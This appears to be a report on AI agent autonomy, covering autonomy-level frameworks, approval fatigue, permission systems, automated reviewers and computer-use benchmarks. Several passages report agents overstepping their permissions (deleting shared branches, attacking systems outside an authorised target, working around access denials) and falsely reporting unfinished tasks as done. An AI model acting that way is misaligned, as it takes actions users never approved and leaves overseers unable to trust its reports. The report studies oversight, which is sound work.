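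These features would make ChatGPT much more useful on a phone, but nothing in the code suggested that it would be able to tap buttons in other apps. Most of the features rely on permissions that Android already lets users grant to ordinary apps. Sending a "running late" text message requires only one such permission, but sending the same message in WhatsApp would require either a function provided by WhatsApp or control of its screen.

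Google seems to expect more agents on Android. A test version of Android 17 in August included a settings page for keeping track of them, and Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, expected it to cover other companies' agents as well as Google's. Being listed there doesn't give an agent any new powers, though. For now, an ordinary assistant that needs to operate other apps on the phone has to ask its user to turn on an accessibility service. It can instead work from a cloud computer, where Android's app restrictions don't apply, but then it can't use the phone's apps or their logins.

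## Who starts, approves and stops an agent's work

Google has Gemini leave payment to the user. Google could instead have made the assistant ask before every tap, which would have given the user a much larger part in the task.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user's involvement.

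### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues' framework has five levels, each named after the user's role. To compare the levels, they use the same example request in each, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and give the agent the same model and tools.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes lines of code | Plans the work, chooses the sources and decides when to use the agent's help |
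| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data and can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the whole task, asking which topics to explore further | Comments, asks for changes and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision | Supplies the password and accepts or rejects what the agent proposes |
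| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report, finding a way past any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down, but can't redirect it |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent chooses a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm. The user can reject that format and see others, but someone in a hurry will probably accept it.

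### A weak agent that nobody watches

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. One of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and does many calculations without supervision. They describe it as having high autonomy but low agency, because it can do so little.

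A weak agent that nobody watches is therefore highly autonomous by their definition. That definition is sensible for anyone who wants to know whether a person would catch a mistake. If the calculator used the wrong exchange rate, it could put errors in a year's invoices before anyone noticed.

The calculator fits the description of level 5 less well. A level 5 agent plans over long periods, makes all the decisions and changes its approach when something blocks it. The calculator has almost nothing to decide, so its user gives up very little by not watching. The definition depends only on how involved the user is, but the description of level 5 also depends on the agent having decisions to make.

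A developer can reduce a capable agent's autonomy by making it ask more questions, but having a weak agent ask fewer won't make it competent. For example, an agent that can't read a booking page will fail whether or not someone is watching.

Capability returns in the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy, which they call an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, T, it gets level 5. If not, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on:

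measured level = highest level at which the success rate is at least T

The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. Suppose T is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. The test puts it at level 3. But if its developer sells it with no way for the user to give advice, customers will have a level 5 agent that fails on 40% of tasks.

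### Five ways to keep a person involved

The most cautious control is to require a person's approval for each action. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Reviewing each action gives the user a chance to catch almost any mistake, but a long task can produce hundreds of requests.

A developer can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only for sensitive actions, such as purchases. OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, a set of written instructions on when to stop for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy in realistic workplace applications, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, that rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of data leaks stayed about the same,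 at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

With *standing permission*, the user approves a type of action once, for a session or indefinitely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Some of these rules allow any program written in Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

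Standing rules save time but seem to give less protection than case-by-case decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules in advance with people who decided case by case. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower among the rule-writers. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points. A rule also has to cover situations its writer hasn't seen yet. But the people who decided case by case still approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw.

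With *interruption*, the agent carries on unless the user stops it. This suits work that the user can watch and undo, such as editing a draft. It is much less useful for sending an email, since the message may have gone by the time the user objects.

In a *handover*, the agent returns control to the person. Amazon's cloud service for building agents distinguishes this from approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). With "user confirmation", a person approves a proposed action, while "return of control" lets the person change the action's details or add information before it goes ahead.

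An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. OpenAI reports that in Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, the model makes a sensible assumption where it can, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions.

### Why people approve without reading

Most approval requests are harmless, so reading them carefully rarely changes the answer. After dozens of them, many people click "approve" out of habit, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%.

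Careful readers would approve nearly every permission request if nearly every request were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

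The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But low stakes don't explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) draws a conclusion that many people would find surprising, which is that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Each routine request uses some of the attention that a dangerous one will need. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

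share of dangerous actions caught = q × p

Here q is the share of dangerous actions that the harness shows to the person, and p is the chance that the person rejects one. If the harness asks about everything, q is 1, but late in a session p may be only 5%, so the person would catch 5% of dangerous actions. If a filter instead shows the person only commands that look risky, there are few requests and p might stay near 17%. Even if the filter missed 30% of dangerous commands, the person would catch 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%, more than twice as many as without the filter. Neither rate is high enough to protect a company's only copy of its accounts.

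Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. One such request was to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

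Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie elsewhere. Suppose an agent asks to copy some payslips into a folder called "Flat". That seems harmless unless the user remembers agreeing an hour earlier to share the folder with a letting agent.

People object more often when they see a whole plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans because of preferences rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which the payslip request doesn't.

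In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. The reviewer, a second model, checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and Claude then looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the change moves the user from approver towards observer, although the user can still interrupt.

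### How people supervise agents in practice

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied how much freedom people give agents, using two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service that other companies use to build agents with Claude. Anthropic could examine these calls only one at a time, because it couldn't reliably link them into complete tasks. The second is Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, but these were mostly programming. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data rather than having people do it.

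The researchers measured how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

That growth was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. This somewhat supports the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, since users apparently gave the same model longer tasks as they got used to it. Time is a poor measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model can do the same work unsupervised in fewer minutes.

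People also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times.

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that people were steering the work, but they don't measure how often interruptions prevented harm.

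Claude also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for approval in 11%.

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of sampled tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of all the sampled calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, though some of these may have been tests.

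Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is, which complicates the claim that the developer chooses it. Two people can use the same version of Claude Code, and one may read every approval request while the other turns the requests off. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading is little more than an observer, even though the product gives them the role of approver.

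### What products allow

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the five levels in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to describe 30 agents available at the end of 2025. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so the Index records what companies disclose about their products. Several of those products have changed since.

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT generally worked at levels 1 to 3, carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next message. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5. The Index gives Perplexity's Comet its highest rating because users couldn't easily intervene after sending a request. ChatGPT's agent asked for approval at checkout and ranged from level 2 to level 4.

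Agents for businesses worked at level 1 or 2 while an employee chose their triggers, actions and limits, and at levels 3 to 5 once running. A new email or a change in a database could then start them with nobody present. As with a scheduled task, a person authorises the work, but perhaps weeks before it happens and without seeing the email that starts it.

Developers of 20 of the 30 agents described a way to pause or stop them. For four others that could run on their own, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop them, though an undocumented one may exist. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole system, and so would hesitate to stop a single agent that was probably, but not certainly, making a mistake.

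### Knowing when to take over

A control is of little use if people don't know what it is for. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator. All were new to such agents, and each had two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

When making slides, Operator repeatedly prompted people to "take over" so they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One participant complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". The handover worked as OpenAI designed it, but the prompt didn't make clear what the person had to do or when the agent would resume.

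Participants also missed moments when they should have stepped in. Fourteen encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others wanted a pause or stop button, or worried that sending a new message would make the agent lose its progress.

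Participants also differed in how much autonomy they wanted the agents to have. Some wanted to help design each slide, while others were happy to receive a finished set. The agents tended to assume that people wanted little involvement. Even so, participants liked them, and average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task. However, the tasks were deliberately easy, and participants didn't have to live with the consequences of any mistakes.

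### Autonomy granted and autonomy taken

A user *grants* an agent autonomy by letting it act without asking. Turning off permission requests, for example, grants a great deal of autonomy. An agent *takes* autonomy when it goes beyond what the user allowed, whether or not anything stops it. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code). Claude tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

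*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent with many powers may take little initiative and still do harm. Six OpenClaw agents ran for two weeks in February, each with its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and unrestricted shell access. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

The software woke each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed doing. The agents could have used these check-ins to pursue long projects, but they very rarely did. They asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to start during the study, but the agents showed no more initiative after that problem was fixed.

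The agents caused damage when they did act. Some obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive actions. Several reported they had finished a task when they hadn't. One agent disabled its entire email program to keep a secret, without making sure the secret was gone. The agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they would in ordinary use.

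Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them. They place the agents at level 2 on a scale by Mirsky (2025) that runs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while one at level 3 can also recognise its limits and hand over to a person. By contrast, an agent that asks for help more often ranks lower on Feng and colleagues' scale.

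In most of these cases the agent was following someone's instructions, as when text on a web page redirects it. OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its task without encouragement. It gave the model very hard computer security problems, each with one target the model was allowed to attack, and placed a tempting shortcut outside that target, in the systems around the test. The model was supposed to leave the shortcut alone, even after repeated failures.

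OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. The system card gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4%, at its maximum reasoning effort. Astra nearly always failed at the assigned problem, solving it legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards that protect its products, on problems selected as likely to provoke this behaviour.

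The difference between the two models is large, but Astra's result of zero covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. OpenAI makes the same point, and its other tests show that Astra still sometimes goes too far. In one test, when the model met a barrier such as a message denying it access, Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes. In simulated coding work, Astra also sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, though it received about half as many serious warnings as Sol.

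Users often want an agent to find another way when its first attempt fails. If a restaurant has no tables, a good agent tries a different time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after someone denies a permission request. Several participants also described agents that did more than expected within the workspace they had permission to use. A permission system can confine an agent to a folder, but the agent breaks no technical rule if it rewrites every document there when its user wanted one corrected.

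The automated reviewer in Claude Code also has to judge whether the user agreed to an action. In Anthropic's test, an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In these misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. In another case from the incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job". Claude found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

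## How much of the work agents complete

An agent can respect every limit its user sets and still not finish the job. Researchers use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules, to measure how often agents finish.

### How a benchmark marks an agent

A computer-use benchmark gives every agent the same starting state and instruction, limits the number of steps, and has a program check the result. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates this with a small spreadsheet. The agent is told to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save. It clicks the cell, types 200 and presses Enter. The program then opens the saved file and checks whether C5 shows 200 and the other cells are unchanged. The check doesn't use the agent's own report, so an agent can't pass by falsely claiming to have saved the file.

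OSWorld applies this method to 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, most of them in one or two applications. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. The agent either passes or fails each task. When Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

Some of the failures came from errors in the benchmark. According to gentic.news, the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, fixed more than 300 problems in the tasks in July 2025. A year later, the best scores on it were above 85%. R&D World (2026) listed 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in June. The highest official score, reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), was 90.2% on 25 July, by Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system built around a model that could run code as well as click. The best result for a model working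 only through the screen was 86.0%, by Claude Fable 5.

These scores are well above the human score, but people attempted the original tasks, which contained faults. The human score is also an average across people, not the best anyone could do.

Small differences between the leaders mean little. Fable 5 was ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about ten tasks, and each model had only one run. If the 369 tasks were a random sample of desktop work, the margin of error on a score of 86% would be about 3.5 points either way.

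The step limit can affect the score much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% when limited to 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A score published without its step limit is therefore hard to interpret.

### Longer tasks that change partway through

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., June 2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 steps.

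In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It follows a tutorial, finds the right amount among messy receipts, traces the order through an email account and a bank account, and gets an employee detail from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

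For tasks that leave out a fact the agent needs, the benchmark includes a simulated user, a program that is given a few facts about the task and answers questions only from those. An agent that guesses instead of asking may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues also built 31 imitation websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that they can send messages partway through a task and inspect the final state of each site.

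Pass-or-fail marking would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only the last check. Each task therefore has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores:

full completion = (tasks with every checkpoint met) / (all tasks)

partial credit = average share of the marks earned per task

Ordinary programs do most of the marking. AI models judge questions such as whether an edited image looks right, which account for 11.5% of the total score.

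The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% while using less than a fifth as many tokens. On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero even where partial credit stayed high.

Agents failed because they forgot conditions in the instruction, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because of problems with clicking or coding.

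Whether full or partial completion matters more depends on the task. A half-finished expense claim brings no reimbursement, but a half-sorted folder of photographs still saves its owner some time. Scoring only full completion can also be harsh, because an agent that meets 26 of 27 checkpoints gets no credit.

### Which OSWorld 2.0 scores are comparable

Scores rose quickly after June, but the tasks also changed. The benchmark's developers released a revised set in August. Anthropic then tested Claude Fable 5.1 on that set with later corrections, including some that Anthropic made to the tasks and the marking. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the part of the August set that works without internet access. The table combines their figures with others collected by Steel.dev, which tracks published results. Scores are best compared within each group in the table.

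| Test conditions | Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June tasks, run by the benchmark's authors | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| August tasks with further fixes, run by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| August tasks, offline part only | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% |
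| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | 70.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% |
| Runs by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 5 appears three times, with partial credit ranging from 68.3% to 75.4%. That seven-point spread is wider than the gap between most neighbouring models. Claude Fable 5 scored 66.1% earlier and almost seven points higher when Anthropic reran the test, under the same model name. Much of the rise from 20.6% to 41.7% in a few months is probably real, but because scores under one model name vary this much, it doesn't show that ability doubled.

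Even within the offline group, companies calculated scores differently. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, which slightly inflates its score. Anthropic averaged five runs for Fable 5.1 and counted a task as zero whenever the model's safety restrictions interrupted it. That may understate what the model can do, but customers would face the same restrictions.

Fable 5.1 earned full marks on 41.7% of tasks and scored 77.9% overall, which means it averaged about 62% on the tasks it didn't complete. So it typically gets well into a long task but leaves part of it wrong or undone.

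Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Astra was much faster than a person, who needs 1.6 hours, but a person would normally be expected to finish the task, and someone has to find and fix Astra's mistakes.

Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 scores for the models in two November 2026 announcements, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI says computer use improved again in its new models.

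### Browsers and phones

Short office tasks in a browser are now easy for the best agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, set 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked from screenshots, with no accessibility tree or direct access to the files. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, with partial credit allowed.

Two tasks that involved following a drawn line accounted for most of the points these models lost. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks. The company had planned to publish a benchmark, but it couldn't find a fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the top models on browser use. When it replaced the browser with code tools, the top models scored two or three points higher for a third to half the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code.

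In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argued that older benchmarks had inflated agents' scores by giving them mostly static environments and clean text descriptions of the screen. The office-task result weakens the objection about text descriptions, because agents did nearly all the tasks without them. But the tasks were static, without the surprise emails of OSWorld 2.0, so the result doesn't address the objection about static environments. Steelman Labs also cited a best score of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, another demanding benchmark. OpenAI has since reported 59.3% for Astra.

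The AndroidWorld benchmark tests agents on tasks in the apps of a simulated Android phone, and by late 2025 the best agents completed more than 90% of them. Kong and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, *MobileWorld* (2025), which has 201 tasks. Most involve several apps, and some leave out details that the agent has to ask for. The best system at the time completed 51.7% of the tasks.

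Phones also make it harder for an agent to keep track of a task. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that a phone shows less at once than a desktop and sends more transitions between apps through the operating system. On a real phone, the agent also has to be allowed into the apps. A simulated phone doesn't log the agent out as WeChat did, so a high score in simulation can't predict whether the agent can do the same task for a customer.

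### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small chance of error at each step can ruin a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake is fatal. Its chance of completing n steps is:

success rate = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 30-step task 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), but a 318-step task only 4% of the time. To complete the 318-step task 90% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in every 3,000 steps. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore make a large difference on a task that takes an afternoon, even if it is too small to notice on one that takes two minutes.

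Real agents don't follow this formula because most mistakes aren't fatal. If the agent on the dentist's website clicks "Wednesday", it can see the wrong day's appointments and go back. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and r the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, the formula becomes:

success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes completes a 318-step task about 20% of the time, compared with 73% if it repairs 90% of them. Learning to repair mistakes can help an agent as much as learning to avoid them.

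Agents seem to have plenty of room for improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, they used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors. Some errors, such as forgetting a condition the user set, produce no error message to prompt a repair.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, in which case a second attempt would usually succeed where the first had failed. Artificial Analysis found that retries helped less than that. For four of the models it tested, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. A model that misreads a certain kind of chart will probably misread it again, so paying for five attempts would help little.

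Difficulty also varies within a task. Of the 318 steps in an average run, perhaps 300 are routine and a handful determine the outcome, such as deciding whether to ask the user about a conflicting receipt. A high step count is a useful warning that an agent may fail, but it isn't enough to calculate the agent's success rate.

### When the marking is wrong

Dong and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed the screenshots and actions from every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

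By one estimate, 15.3% of recorded failures should not have counted against the agent, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. On WebArena, for example, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible as set. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. In another case, a search engine returned an error, and the agent then met a test designed to keep out bots.

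The error rate was 17.5% for the 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified, even after the 2025 corrections. It was zero for 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in a business system.

The effect on a score depends on how many failures the agent had. If 17.5% of failures were wrongly scored, an agent that scored 86% would have completed about 88.5% of tasks, while one that scored 40% would have completed about 50.5%. The rate probably differs between agents, though. A strong agent fails few tasks through its own mistakes, so impossible tasks make up a larger share of its failures. On an old benchmark, the last few points may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the agent's ability.

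Dong and colleagues didn't check any passes, so these corrections can only raise scores. Checkers can also pass work that should fail. Yuan and colleagues describe a task to find the shortest walking route, which an agent could pass with a driving route if the checker looked only at the places along the way. They searched for such loopholes before release, partly by having coding agents try to exploit them.

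A final check can also miss how an agent reached its result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 smaller goals, most of which depend on earlier ones. An AI judge assesses progress at each step. The team first tested such judges against 67,264 human labels. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. It sometimes took more than 50 steps unrelated to any of the goals, even in runs where it met them all.

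### Whether scores carry over to other software

A buyer wants to know how well an agent will work with their own office programs, most of which aren't in any benchmark. To find out, Wei and colleagues tested agents in OpenComputer on 1,000 new tasks in 33 desktop applications. The table compares the results with the scores developers had published for the same models on OSWorld-Verified.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Drop in points |
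|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 14.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 23.9 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 35.2 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 46.6 |

Every model scored lower on the new benchmark than on the older one, and the small models scored much lower. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model built to operate screens, fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. GUI-OWL scored higher than EvoCUA on the older benchmark but lower on the new one.

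Harder tasks could lower scores in general, and weak models' scores most, but they less easily explain why two models swapped places. A likely reason is that some developers trained their models on tasks much like OSWorld's, so the models learned those applications better than general computer use. Different test conditions may also have contributed, because several developers produced the published scores on their own setups.

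The results are more encouraging for the strongest models. GPT-5.4's score fell by less than seven points on tasks it had presumably never seen, which suggests that most of its ability was general. It also earned 88.4% partial credit, so it came close on many of the tasks it failed.

### Why a success rate doesn't measure autonomy

The best agents can do most short tasks in common programs. In Anthropic's tests, they completed about two-fifths of tasks that would take a person an hour or two. Success rates are good evidence of capability under test conditions, but a model may do better or worse in another harness or with unfamiliar software.

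These rates are of very little use for judging autonomy, because the benchmark fixes it in advance. On OSWorld, every agent works without anyone approving its actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy by how involved the user is, so by their definition Kimi-VL, a small model that scored about 10% on OSWorld-Verified, was as autonomous as Fable 5, which scored 86%.

The macro from the curry example could get a perfect score on a task, because a benchmark restores the same starting state before each run and the "confirm" button never moves.

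Limits on what a product is allowed to do can also lower its score without making it less capable. Google's Gemini would fail any benchmark task that required a paid order, because it leaves payment to the user.

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent can tell when it has failed, which matters when deciding how much to supervise it. In Artificial Analysis's tests, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no problems. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and identifies the other 20% as failures may need less supervision than one that completes 95% and reports success every time.

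## How much control makes an agent autonomous

If autonomy means only that no person is involved, an agent working unsupervised in an empty spreadsheet is as autonomous as one working unsupervised in a bank account. The second agent has far more power, though, and some people would call a system autonomous only if it has at least a certain amount of power. Whether they are right depends partly on what "control" means.

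### Four meanings of control

A phone agent that orders a curry has control in four senses:

- What it *could* do is everything that its model, harness and device make possible. If it can tap anywhere on the checkout page, it could pay.
- What it is *permitted* to do is whatever the user, the operating system and the app allow. The user might let it fill the basket but not pay.
- What it *does* is the course it takes in a particular run, such as adding one curry and a free dessert.
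- What it does *without approval* is the part of that course that no person confirms first, such as choosing the portion size.

An agent can do things that nobody permitted, as when Claude tried to delete branches on a shared server. A user can also permit a payment that the agent is unable to make. Software enforces some permissions, as Android does with the apps in a Gemini session, and these also limit what the agent can do. But an agent that is only instructed to stop before payment can still press the "Pay" button.

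Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy only by what an agent does without approval, whereas concerns about an agent's power are mostly about what it could do.

### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat power and independence as separate dimensions. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on each of four:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its scale is adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars.
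- *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
- *Goal complexity* runs from one simple aim to goals that the agent has to break into many parts and balance against each other. At the top of the scale, the agent can also generate goals of its own.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

The efficacy score combines how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it is in. The environment can be simulated, like a board game; "mediated", where the agent affects the outside world only through people; or physical. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. A limited ability to change a simulated environment scores 1, and each step up in causal effect or in the kind of environment adds a point, up to 5 for near-total control of a physical environment.

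| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score because both carry out long sequences of actions without supervision. Their efficacy differs because AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game.

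The three kinds of environment (simulated, mediated and physical) don't fit software agents very well. When an agent pays for a curry, the charge is real, no person has to act between the agent and the bank, and the agent doesn't touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in a mediated environment, with some capacity to act more directly through a computer. They describe their scores as rough guides and suggest a more exact measure of causal effect, called empowerment.

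### Counting what an agent could do

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over what it later senses. This single measure was meant to cover cases as different as a bacterium near sugar and a person with money in the bank, since both have more options than they would without the sugar or the money.

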